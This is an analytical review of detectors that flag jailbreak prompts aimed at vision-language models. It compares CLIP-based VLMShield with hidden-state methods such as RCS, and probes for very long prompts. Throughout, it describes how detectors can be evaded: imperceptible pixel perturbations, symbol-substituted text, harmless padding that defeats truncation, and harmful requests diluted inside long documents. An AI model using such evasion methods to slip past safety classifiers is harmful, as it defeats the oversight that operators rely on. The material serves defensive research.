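Qi and colleagues tested VLMShield on held-out prompts from JailbreakV-28K and on five other collections, including VLSafe, a set of direct harmful prompts. They compared it with several defences for LLaVA-1.5 13B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The table gives miss rates in per cent for VLMShield and the two defences that use the model's internals.

| Test prompts | VLMShield | VLMGuard (LLaVA / Qwen) | ASTRA (LLaVA / Qwen) |
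|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV-28K, image-based | 0.19 | 16.37 / 11.82 | 5.21 / 2.14 |
| JailbreakV-28K, text-based | 0.00 | 9.26 / 5.72 | 3.88 / 1.72 |
| FigStep | 0.00 | 13.83 / 9.46 | 7.33 / 1.80 |
| HADES | 2.13 | 22.95 / 13.96 | 14.86 / 7.83 |
| AdvBench-M | 0.41 | 9.84 / 8.66 | 13.48 / 6.33 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.71 | 12.90 / 9.05 | 8.62 / 4.12 |
| VLSafe | 1.62 | 15.27 / 10.32 | 8.03 / 3.70 |

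VLMShield misses at most 0.19% of prompts from the collection it was trained on and at most 2.13% from the others. The small increase is encouraging, but FigStep should probably not count as unfamiliar, because JailbreakV-28K contains FigStep attacks.

VLMShield never uses the model it protects, so its results for LLaVA and Qwen could hardly have differed. Qi and colleagues report the same results for both and take this as a sign that VLMShield works across models. The results confirm that an operator can move VLMShield to another VLM without refitting it, but they are not a second test of its accuracy.

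The missed HADES prompts contain very small perturbations that change each pixel value by less than 2 on a scale of 255. According to Qi and colleagues, these shift CLIP's [CLS] vector just far enough to cross the decision boundary. The missed AdvBench-M prompts replace letters with numbers and symbols, which breaks the words into unusual tokens. An attacker who knows about the detector could look for such changes.

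### Some of the baselines are not detectors

The comparison with other defences is less informative than it appears in the table, because many of them don't flag prompts. ASTRA changes the model's activations to steer it away from harmful answers, SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, and ECSO checks the model's answer and generates a new one if the first is unsafe.

These methods presumably fail only when the model gives a harmful answer, while VLMShield fails whenever a harmful prompt gets past its detector. This difference probably puts VLMShield at a disadvantage, since the other methods' failure rates exclude harmful prompts that the model refuses by itself. On text-based JailbreakV-28K prompts, SelfReminder's failure rate is 70.87% with LLaVA but 8.40% with Qwen, so the rate depends a lot on the model's own safety training.

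Other differences favour VLMShield. It was trained on 22,400 JailbreakV-28K prompts, while SelfReminder, for example, wasn't trained on any. CIDER looks only for perturbed images, so it isn't surprising that it misses 61.30% of the attacks in AdvBench-M, which are in the text.

Qi and colleagues may have tested a different method from the published MirrorCheck. They describe it as comparing an image with a denoised version, but the method of Fares and colleagues compares the image with a picture generated from the protected model's description. LLaVA and Qwen would describe at least some images differently, yet MirrorCheck's miss rates are identical for both models on all seven test sets.

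VLMGuard is the most relevant baseline because it detects harmful prompts before the model answers. VLMShield outperforms it by a wide margin on every test set. But VLMGuard learns mainly from unlabelled prompts, so its higher miss rates could be due as much to weaker training data as to its use of hidden states.

### The choice of encoder

The standard version of VLMShield uses the encoder ViT-L/14, a CLIP model. Qi and colleagues also tried ViT-H/14, a larger CLIP model, and SigLIP-L, which comes from a related family trained to score each image–text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch.

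| Encoder | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.00% | 3.67% | 0.34 s |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.00% | 2.96% | 0.57 s |
| SigLIP-L | 3.05% | 4.83% | 0.35 s |

Qi and colleagues chose ViT-L/14 because ViT-H/14 takes 68% longer. They suspect SigLIP-L does worse because of its different training objective, but they tested only one SigLIP model.

The test also covers a narrow range of prompts. The harmless prompts are MM-Vet's 218 questions, so the gap between the two CLIP models' false-positive rates amounts to only one or two prompts. The harmful prompts are all text-based attacks from JailbreakV-28K, the collection used to train VLMShield. The ablation therefore doesn't show how well any of the encoders detects attacks in images, where the choice of image encoder should matter most.

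A classifier trained on one encoder's vectors won't work with another's, so VLMShield depends on CLIP much as a hidden-state detector depends on its VLM. But the operator decides when to change the encoder, whereas the provider of a closed VLM can change the model at any time.

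## Turning long prompts into one feature vector

VLMShield's classifier always takes 768 numbers for the text, regardless of the prompt's length. Long prompts exceed CLIP's input limit, so Qi and colleagues split them into chunks and average the chunks' vectors. Detectors that use hidden states don't need to split the text, but they still have to use one token's state or combine several.

An attacker can make a prompt as long as the model allows. If the harmful request is one sentence in ten pages, the method of combining the text into one vector determines how much that sentence can affect the score.

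### Why CLIP stops at 77 tokens

CLIP's text encoder adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. OpenAI capped the text length to save computation, and the encoder has position vectors for only 77 tokens. Two of these are special tokens that open and close the text, which leaves 75 for content, or perhaps 60 words of ordinary English. That is enough for most captions, but many jailbreak prompts are much longer.

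The simplest solution is truncation, which keeps the first 75 tokens and drops the rest. A role-play jailbreak may describe a character for several paragraphs before making the request, so the truncated text would contain only the start of the description. An attacker could also begin any harmful prompt with 75 harmless tokens. Nothing after them would affect CLIP's vector, but the protected model would still receive the whole prompt.

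Qi and colleagues plotted the joint text and image vectors in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily when the text was truncated but formed separate clusters when it was chunked. The plots are weak evidence about detection, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separable in the full 1,536. A miss rate for a classifier trained on truncated text would have been more informative, though the padding trick is reason enough not to truncate.

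### How VLMShield weights the chunks

VLMShield splits a prompt into 75-token chunks, and neighbouring chunks share 10 tokens. For example, it splits a 200-token prompt into tokens 1–75, 66–140 and 131–200.

CLIP encodes each chunk separately, and the state of its [EOS] token becomes the chunk's vector $e_i$. The chunk's weight is its average cosine similarity to the other chunks:

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_{k \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_k)}{n-1}.$$

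The text vector is the weighted average

$$E_{\text{text}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Suppose the first two of three chunks have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the third has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The first two chunks each get a weight of $(0.8+0.3)/2 = 0.55$, and the third gets $(0.3+0.3)/2 = 0.30$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.40, gives 39%, 39% and 21%. A plain average would give each chunk 33%.

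So a chunk that differs from the rest counts for less. Qi and colleagues consider this an advantage because the most central content typically contains the prompt's main intent. That is plausible when the whole prompt is about one harmful subject. In a role-play jailbreak, though, the central content may be the role-play, and the harmful request may be the chunk that differs. The detector could still recognise the role-play as typical of jailbreaks, but this wouldn't help with a harmful request inside an ordinary document.

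To see how the effect grows with length, suppose that all chunks but one have a similarity of $a$ to each other and $b$ to the odd one. The odd chunk's share of the weight is

$$\frac{b}{(n-2)a + 2b}.$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, the odd chunk gets 21% of the weight among three chunks and 4.3% among ten. A plain average of ten chunks would give it 10%. Most of the dilution therefore comes from averaging, and the weighting makes it worse by a factor of at most $a/b$, or about 2.7 here. In Qi and colleagues' test with one harmful chunk among harmless ones, the miss rate rose from 0.48% for five chunks to 8.73% for 100.

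For a single chunk, $n-1$ is zero and the formula's weight is undefined, so the software presumably uses the chunk's vector unchanged. For two chunks, both weights equal the same cosine similarity, so the result is always the plain average. The weighting can therefore only make a difference with three or more chunks, or more than 140 tokens.

Averaging also discards the order of the chunks and most of the connections between them. An attacker could define two harmless-looking terms in the first chunk and, in the fourth, ask the model to combine them. CLIP would encode the fourth chunk without access to the definitions. Qi and colleagues describe their procedure as capturing dependencies between chunks, but the chunks interact only through the similarity weights.

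### What the ablations show

Qi and colleagues compared their weighting with a plain average and with max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each of the 768 positions. If two chunks have the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), max-pooling gives (0.9, 0.8), which resembles neither. The last column shows the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the harmful and harmless vectors are.

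| Method | Miss rate | False-positive rate | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.46% | 3.70% | 0.692 |
| Max-pooling | 5.39% | 5.71% | 0.507 |
| Weighted average | 0.00% | 3.67% | 0.835 |

Weighting seems to help, though a plain average already catches more than 98% of these prompts. Like most of VLMShield's harmful training data, they are text-based attacks from JailbreakV-28K, so weighting may work less well on attacks with a different structure.

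Most of the harmless MM-Vet questions are short enough to fit in one chunk, so the ablation provides little evidence about long harmless prompts, such as a question about a pasted contract. An operator would most need to know the false-positive rate on those long prompts.

The chunks overlap so that a short phrase cut off at the edge of one chunk still appears whole in another. With an overlap of 10 tokens, this works for any phrase of up to 11 tokens.

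| Overlap | Miss rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 0.47% | 0.30 s |
| 5 tokens | 0.36% | 0.33 s |
| 10 tokens | 0.00% | 0.34 s |
| 20 tokens | 0.00% | 0.47 s |

False-positive rates ranged from 3.64% to 3.72%, a difference of less than one MM-Vet question. Even with no overlap, VLMShield misses fewer than one in 200 of these attacks, so the overlap matters less than the averaging method.

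The detection times are hard to explain. Increasing the overlap from 10 tokens to 20 produces about 18% more chunks for a long text, but detection takes 38% longer. Qi and colleagues also tried 50-token chunks, which produce about 60% more chunks, but detection took only 9% longer, with the same miss rate and false-positive rate. Small differences in these timings probably don't mean much.

### Encoders for longer text

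An encoder that accepts more text would need fewer chunks. Long-CLIP, a modified version of CLIP, accepts up to 248 tokens. It stretches CLIP's position vectors over more positions and was trained further on long image captions.

A 200-token prompt would fit whole into Long-CLIP, so the encoder could relate the end of the prompt to its beginning. With a 10-token overlap, a 1,000-token prompt would need five chunks instead of 16. Averaging five chunks should dilute a harmful sentence less, but dilution would still be a problem for longer documents.

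Qi and colleagues compared three encoders for VLMShield, but none was designed for long text, so it is unclear whether Long-CLIP would improve detection. Long-CLIP is trained on long captions that describe pictures in detail, and this training may not help much with role-play scripts or encoded text.

### The last token compared with averages

The last-token state depends on the entire prompt, so a detector that uses it doesn't need to split the prompt into chunks. An attacker can't place a request beyond the detector's length limit without also placing it beyond the model's.

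This doesn't guarantee that the state contains enough information about every part of the prompt. One could instead average the hidden states of all tokens, or of the last few. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compares these options for both versions of RCS, using three layers of LLaVA-1.6. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

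| Hidden states used | KCD, layers 14 / 15 / 16 | MCD, layers 14 / 15 / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 96.4 / 96.9 / 97.7 | 97.4 / 98.0 / 98.6 |
| Average of last five tokens | 89.4 / 90.4 / 90.8 | 91.4 / 92.3 / 92.5 |
| Average of all tokens | 75.6 / 73.0 / 72.7 | 75.3 / 73.8 / 73.8 |

The last token clearly works best at every layer. The RCS paper suggests that averaging mixes a sparse safety signal with irrelevant information from other tokens. Images probably make this much worse. In LLaVA-1.5, an image adds 576 tokens, so with a 20-token question it would make up 97% of the average. Most text tokens also come before the end of the request, so their states can't reflect all of it.

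Averaging the last five tokens lowers performance by five to seven points, which is more surprising. In LLaVA's format, these tokens probably all belong to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If so, they come after the whole prompt, and irrelevant words can't explain the drop. The signal may be strongest at the exact position where the model is about to begin its answer, which is how the RCS paper interprets the result.

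We can't learn much about long prompts from this comparison, because RCS's test sets are mostly short requests and questions. A last-token detector could do well on these and still miss a harmful sentence in a long document.

### Probes often fail on much longer prompts

Google DeepMind has tested much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like the layer classifiers in LoD, a probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states. The work informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini.

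Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. For the long-prompt tests, they combined requests with entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. If $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $w$ is a learned vector, the result is

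$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 50 others averages 6.3. If the same request is part of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's average of −1.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight heavily. This helps, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens have more than 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one.

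Kramár and colleagues' solution is to average only within a window of 10 neighbouring tokens. The window moves along the prompt, and the probe uses the highest result:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar v_t,$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. (The full version adds up ten sets of weights and scores.) Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt no longer dilutes the score of the harmful passage.

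| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in moving windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest moving average of token scores | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single-token scores, 20 sets | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

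The first two probes do reasonably well on short attacks but miss nearly all the long ones. The attention probe can handle long prompts when it is trained on them, but that training took 22 times as many resources. The moving-window probe does nearly as well without any long training prompts.

The last two rows show the drawback of taking a maximum. A longer prompt gives the probe more chances to find something that looks harmful, and one version flags 82% of long harmless prompts. Averaging over a small window seems to reduce this problem by smoothing out isolated high scores.

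VLMShield could use a similar approach by classifying each chunk separately and taking the highest score. The max-pooling in Qi and colleagues' ablation instead combines the vectors before classifying them. Classifying chunks separately should prevent dilution, but the false positive rate could rise quickly with the number of chunks. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 63% of harmless prompts with 100 chunks.

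These tests cover only cyberattacks, and their long prompts contain only text and code, so the results don't show how probes behave when the extra length comes from images. The jump in length is also far larger than most VLM detectors would need to handle, so failures at a few thousand tokens may be much less severe.

Kramár and colleagues didn't include a last-token probe in their main comparison, so RCS's use of the last token remains untested at this length. Some indirect evidence supports it. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, it missed 6.06% of the long attacks and 8.58% of the short ones. A model's answer depends on its state at the end of the input, so that state can apparently retain information about a short harmful passage in a very long prompt. But the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the long attacks. Both models were also explicitly told to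 look for misuse, whereas a detector such as RCS uses the state that forms while the model prepares an ordinary answer, which may retain less.

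## Which feature space separates harmful prompts better

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compares hidden states with embeddings from separate encoders and concludes that access to the protected model's internals is essential. Qi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that CLIP features separate harmful prompts from harmless ones better than a VLM's hidden states do.

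Both comparisons vary more than the features. The detectors, the training data and the choice of layer also differ, and these differences could explain much of the disagreement.

### RCS's tests of FLAVA and CLIP

FLAVA is a separate encoder that can process a text and an image together and produce one 768-number embedding for the pair. This avoids a weakness of VLMShield's joined CLIP vector, whose two halves come from encoders that don't exchange information. The RCS paper uses FLAVA to test whether a detector needs the protected model, and reports which classifiers did best on its embeddings.

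It also tests two detectors that use CLIP's text and image embeddings, joined into 1,536 numbers as in VLMShield. One is a version of JailDAM, with an autoencoder trained only on harmless prompts. (As described, it rebuilds the CLIP embeddings directly, without JailDAM's list of unsafe concepts, so it may be a simplification.) The other, JailDAM-RCS, adds a second autoencoder trained on harmful prompts and compares the two rebuilding errors:

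$$s(x) = E_{\text{harmless}}(x) - E_{\text{harmful}}(x).$$

If the harmless autoencoder rebuilds a prompt with an error of 0.3 and the harmful one with an error of 0.1, the score is 0.2, which suggests that the prompt is harmful.

The table gives AUROC in per cent on RCS's main test set. The ranges cover three models: LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. For KCD and MCD, they also cover the three selected layers of each model.

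| Features | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | K-means clustering | 59.8 |
| FLAVA | Logistic regression | 61.7 |
| CLIP | One autoencoder | 78.9 |
| CLIP | Two autoencoders (JailDAM-RCS) | 91.5 |
| Hidden states | HiddenDetect | 75.9–90.1 |
| Hidden states | KCD | 92.5–97.7 |
| Hidden states | MCD | 95.0–98.6 |

Hidden states give the best results, and the advantage looks real. MCD on layer 22 of Qwen2.5-VL and JailDAM-RCS both flag about 24% of harmless prompts, but MCD misses 1.8% of harmful prompts while JailDAM-RCS misses 6.6%.

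But calling hidden states "essential" is too strong. JailDAM-RCS has a higher AUROC than HiddenDetect on all three VLMs, even though HiddenDetect reads their hidden states. KCD on InternVL3 beats JailDAM-RCS by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, with standard deviations of 2.1 to 4.1 points between runs. The detector also matters at least as much as the features here. Adding a second autoencoder raised CLIP's AUROC by 12.6 points, and the best hidden-state result is 7.1 points above that.

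KCD and MCD also used RCS's trained compression network, which was not applied to the CLIP vectors. On LLaVA, hidden states outperform CLIP even without the network. On InternVL3, they reach at most 88.5% without it, below CLIP's 91.5%, so their advantage there depends on the network. The obvious next step would have been to train the same network on CLIP vectors.

### FLAVA does much better in the one-class test

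FLAVA's AUROC of about 60% is surprising because the RCS paper reports much better results for it in a simpler test. That test copies JailDAM's setup. The detectors train on 414 harmless MM-Vet v2 questions and no harmful prompts, and are then tested on telling the remaining MM-Vet v2 questions from attacks in MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K.

The paper tries two simple rules, without a compression network. One flags prompts that are far from their three nearest harmless neighbours. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance to the harmless prompts. These are the overall AUROC values in per cent:

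| Features | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 88.7 | 97.7 |
| LLaVA, layer 16 | 96.4 | 99.4 |

LLaVA's hidden states separate harmful prompts better than FLAVA's features under both the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. With the Mahalanobis distance, the share of wrongly ranked pairs of prompts is 0.6% for LLaVA and 2.3% for FLAVA. But FLAVA with the Mahalanobis distance does better than LLaVA with nearest neighbours, so testing each feature space with a different rule could have led to the opposite conclusion.

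The test is also easy, because all its harmless prompts come from one benchmark. FLAVA's 97.7% may have little to do with harm.

The FLAVA results fell from 97.7% to about 60% on the main test set, which is harder, but the detectors also changed from distance rules to K-means and logistic regression. K-means groups prompts without using labels, and logistic regression can only draw a linear boundary. We can't tell how much of the fall comes from the new prompts and how much from the new detectors. Running MCD on FLAVA embeddings would have answered this.

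The FLAVA classifiers may also have learned from the mix of training prompts to treat an image as a sign of harm. In RCS's training data, 550 of the 768 prompts with images are harmful (72%), compared with 450 of the 1,232 text-only prompts (37%). In the test data, only 350 of the 800 prompts with images are harmful (44%), compared with half of the text-only prompts. A classifier that flagged all prompts with images and no others would catch 39% of the harmful test prompts and flag 45% of the harmless ones, which is worse than chance.

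Logistic regression on FLAVA catches 37.6% and flags 18.0%. The first figure is close to this prediction but the second is much lower, so images can't be the whole explanation. The hidden-state detectors use the same training mix, but MCD and KCD may be less exposed to this problem because they compare a new image question with both attacks and harmless image questions from MM-Vet, instead of drawing a single linear boundary.

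### VLMShield's plots

Qi and colleagues compared feature spaces mainly with t-SNE. This method draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a page and tries to keep near neighbours together. They plotted three kinds of features:

- VLMShield's joined CLIP vector.
- A combination of ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network, and TF-IDF, which describes a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight.
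- The last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

One set of plots shows harmless captioned images from GPT4V-Caption and CC3M, jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28K and direct harmful prompts from MM-SafetyBench. With ResNet-50 and TF-IDF, all the groups mix. Qwen's hidden states form partial groups that overlap a lot. The CLIP features clearly separate the harmless group from the harmful ones.

Qi and colleagues also test whether collections with the same kind of attack end up close together. They use three collections of image-based jailbreaks (JailbreakV-28K, FigStep and HADES), two of text-based jailbreaks (JailbreakV-28K and AdvBench-M) and two of direct harmful prompts (MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe). Collections of the same kind lie close together with CLIP but form separate fragments with Qwen's hidden states. Qi and colleagues argue that CLIP must be capturing what the attacks mean, because features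 that captured only the quirks of each dataset would have scattered the collections.

This result has other explanations. JailbreakV-28K contains FigStep attacks, so two of the three image-based collections overlap. Collections of the same kind can also share a format. For instance, pictures of written instructions look alike whatever the instructions are about.

The bigger problem is that a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence about a detector that uses thousands of dimensions, since overlap in the plot doesn't rule out accurate detection. In the RCS paper's plot of its full data at layer 16 of LLaVA, harmless and harmful prompts overlap substantially, yet KCD reaches an AUROC of 96.1% on the uncompressed states from that layer. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's hidden states also overlap in the plots by Qi and colleagues, but MCD reaches 98.1% with layer 22 of the same model, although on different test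 data and at a different layer from the plots.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Qi and colleagues also report MMD values, as they did for their ways of combining chunks. The MMD compares two groups of vectors using a similarity function $k$, called a kernel. If $x$ and $x'$ are random harmless prompts and $y$ and $y'$ are random harmful ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

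The MMD is large when prompts resemble others in their own group much more than they resemble prompts in the other group. It is zero when the two groups have the same distribution. These are the values for VLMShield's CLIP features:

| | Image-based jailbreaks | Text-based jailbreaks | Direct harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 0.866 | 0.906 | 0.746 |
| Image-based jailbreaks | – | 1.000 | 0.870 |
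| Text-based jailbreaks | | – | 0.879 |

Harmless prompts differ from all three harmful groups, but the largest distance is between the two kinds of jailbreak, and direct harmful prompts are closer to harmless prompts than to either kind of jailbreak. If CLIP's features mainly reflected harm, we would expect the harmful groups to be closer to each other than to the harmless group. Qi and colleagues interpret the value of 1.000 as a sign that the features capture patterns specific to text and image attacks. They may well be right, but those patterns could come from the format of an attack rather than its purpose. VLMShield's nonlinear classifier can still learn several separate harmful groups, so these distances need not hurt its accuracy on familiar attacks, but they make success on a new kind of attack less certain.

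The MMD values also can't show whether CLIP features separate harmful prompts better than hidden states do, because there are none for Qwen's hidden states. Even if there were, the comparison would depend on the kernel, which Qi and colleagues don't specify.

For an invented example, put two harmless prompts at 0 and 1 on a line, put two harmful ones at 3 and 4, and use the kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2}$. Over all pairs, including each prompt with itself, the average similarity is 0.684 within each group and 0.005 between the groups. The MMD is therefore

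$$\sqrt{0.684 + 0.684 - 2 \times 0.005} \approx 1.17.$$

If we divide all four positions by ten, the groups are just as easy to tell apart, but the MMD falls to 0.41. CLIP embeddings and hidden states have different scales, so a fair comparison would at least have to adjust the kernel to each feature space.

### The final layer is a poor representative

Qwen's last layer is probably not the best one for a comparison. In HiddenDetect's tests on LLaVA, the refusal signal had partly faded by the final layer, and RCS selects layers 20 to 22 of 28 for Qwen2.5-VL. The RCS paper suggests that late layers specialise in predicting the next word and may lose safety information that this prediction doesn't require.

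Research on text-only models gives another reason. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows each prompt's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. Harmless prompts stay among other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreak prompts start near openly harmful ones and later move towards harmless ones. If VLMs behave the same way, jailbreaks look most harmless at the final layer.

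However, the final layer may still contain enough information for a trained classifier, since Wei and colleagues' linear classifiers also worked almost perfectly in deep layers. If so, the overlap in Qwen's plots may come partly from the plotting method or from how Qi and colleagues combined the tokens.

They don't say whether they used the last token or an average. Averaging made RCS much less accurate, but the last token isn't always better. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested a different hidden-state detector in four combinations of model and input type, and the last token beat averaging in three.

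VLMShield's lead over VLMGuard is better evidence for CLIP than the plots are, because both detectors screened the same prompts. A stricter threshold doesn't explain the lead, since VLMShield flags 3.67% of harmless MM-Vet questions and VLMGuard with Qwen flags 3.92%. But the two detectors' training data differ too much for the test to isolate the effect of the features.

### Hidden states may need fewer training examples

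The amount of training data could explain why the two results differ. RCS trains its detectors on 2,000 prompts, while VLMShield trains its classifier on roughly 40,000. If the protected model's hidden states already represent harm in a simple form, a detector can learn to find it from few examples. CLIP's features may contain much of the same information in a form that takes many more examples to learn. Hidden states would then separate harmful prompts better with 2,000 training prompts, but CLIP could come close with 40,000.

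This explanation is plausible but untested. VLMShield's low miss rates don't confirm it, because its harmful training and test prompts overlap in style, and its harmless test questions are easier than RCS's. Nobody knows how VLMShield would do on XSTest, or how MCD would do with 40,000 training prompts.

Azov and colleagues provide some evidence about hidden states from a larger dataset. Their detector, SALLIE, uses about 65,000 labelled prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injections (inputs that try to override an application's instructions). It needs no trained compression network. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the training prompts nearest to the new prompt and calculates the share that are malicious, then averages these shares over the layers.

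SALLIE has higher balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of harmless prompts that pass) than RCS's KCD on all three VLMs in the main test. On one of them, Phi-3.5, SALLIE flags 0.5% of harmless text prompts, while KCD flags 32%. However, KCD catches enough extra attacks to have the higher F1 score on that model. Both detectors use last-token states from the same VLM, so a difference this large can come from the layers, the scoring rule and the threshold alone.

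A brief search found no later study that trains the same kind of detector on both CLIP embeddings and hidden states from the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with VLM tests that apparently include both HiddenDetect and a check based on CLIP similarity. That would be only a partial comparison, because such a check looks for tampered images, whereas VLMShield classifies the whole prompt.

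### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would change only the features. It should include more than one kind of hidden state, because the argument for using the protected model's internal features combines several claims.

| Features | What they would test |
|---|---|
| CLIP's joined text and image vector | How far a separate encoder gets with the same detector and data |
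| The same vector plus the cosine similarity of its halves | Whether CLIP mainly lacks the relation between text and image |
| FLAVA's embedding | Whether processing text and image together helps |
| Last-token state of the protected VLM at a selected layer | Whether hidden states have an advantage at all |
| Last-token state at the final layer | Whether the choice of layer explains the plots for Qwen |
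| Last-token state of another VLM | Whether the detector needs the protected model or just a capable VLM |
| Last-token state of the protected VLM with its safety training removed | Whether safety training supplies the signal |

The comparison should compress the features from each space to 256 numbers with RCS's method, then train the same detectors on them. A linear classifier, a small neural network like VLMShield's, and MCD would cover the main approaches. Training each one on 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 prompts would show whether CLIP catches up with hidden states as the data grow. CLIP should process long prompts in chunks, as VLMShield does, because truncating them would give hidden states an unfair advantage.

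The test data should exclude every attack type and harmless collection used in training. It should also contain matched prompts, so that topic and format don't reveal the label. Text prompts can be matched as in the RCS paper, which checked its choice of layers by pairing harmful AdvBench requests with the most similar harmless Alpaca instructions, as measured by a small sentence encoder. The matching encoder should not be one of those under test, since using pairs that CLIP finds similar would put CLIP at a disadvantage. For prompts with images, each text and each picture should appear once in a harmful prompt and once in a harmless one, as in the example with puppies and anthrax.

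The main result should be the TPR at an FPR of 1%, with thresholds set on harmless prompts outside the test set. With 2,000 harmful test prompts, the difference between TPRs of 95% and 97% would be about three standard errors, large enough to detect reliably. About 5,000 harmless prompts would give around 50 false alarms. The compression networks are small, and RCS ran its experiments on two consumer graphics cards, so computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle.

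If CLIP performed as well as the protected model's internal features at 40,000 prompts, including on the matched image–text prompts, those features would not be essential, though they would still be useful to an operator with few labelled attacks. If CLIP still did much worse, the claim in the RCS paper would be much stronger. If another VLM's hidden states worked as well as the protected model's own, operators of closed models could use an open VLM as the encoder, though this would require extra computation.

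## Whether detectors recognise harmful intent or unfamiliar data

Qi and colleagues trained VLMShield on harmful prompts that all came from JailbreakV-28K and harmless prompts that all came from a set of captioned images. A classifier could therefore label every training prompt correctly by learning to recognise JailbreakV-28K, without learning anything about harm. LoD's layer classifiers have a similar problem, since all their harmful examples come from AdvBench and all their harmless ones from GQA.

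Sceptics suspect that many detectors get their high scores from surface differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as length. In a hypothetical collection, 95% of the jailbreaks but only 2% of the harmless prompts are longer than 75 tokens. A detector that flags every prompt above that length has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%. It would also do well on a new attack collection if those attacks were similarly long. But if 30% of the harmless prompts a company receives contain long pasted contracts or e-mails, the detector flags all of them, and it misses any harmful request of 75 tokens or fewer. Image style, grammar and layout could mislead a detector in the same way.

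One-class detectors have a related problem, since they may flag an ordinary prompt simply because nothing similar was in their training data.

### Text classifiers that fail on new collections

The most direct test of the sceptics' suspicion uses text-only language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on the last-token states of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each SVM learned from harmless prompts in Alpaca and harmful prompts in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, every SVM was at least 98.8% accurate.

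Wang and colleagues then tested the SVMs on three new collections, one of harmless prompts (Dolly) and two of harmful prompts (HarmBench and AdvBench). The table gives the lowest and highest share of prompts flagged across the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
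| ForbiddenQuestions | 4.8–11.0% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these very poor results. When trained on ForbiddenQuestions, the SVMs for six of the seven models did worse than guessing at the threshold used, flagging harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful HarmBench prompts.

Grammar is a likely reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca consists mostly of commands ("give three tips", "write a story"), so an SVM can separate the two by treating questions as harmful. It would then pass most of HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly commands, and flag the many questions in Dolly. If this is right, the experiment shows how badly a classifier can fail when each label's training examples come from a single dataset, but not that the hidden states lack information about harm.

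When trained on BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench, SVMs missed more than half of the harmful prompts whether they used a middle layer or the last layer. Across three models, they detected 31.7% to 46.0% of these prompts with a middle layer and 34.2% to 43.4% with the last layer. The middle-layer result is also relevant to detectors such as RCS, which rely on middle layers.

### Harmless prompts in the style of harmful ones

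Wang and colleagues also checked what the SVMs had learned. They first tested a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often certain words or short phrases occur in a prompt. On prompts from its own training collections, it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The SVMs don't necessarily use the same clues, but high accuracy on these prompts isn't good evidence that a detector recognises intent, because word counts alone can achieve it.

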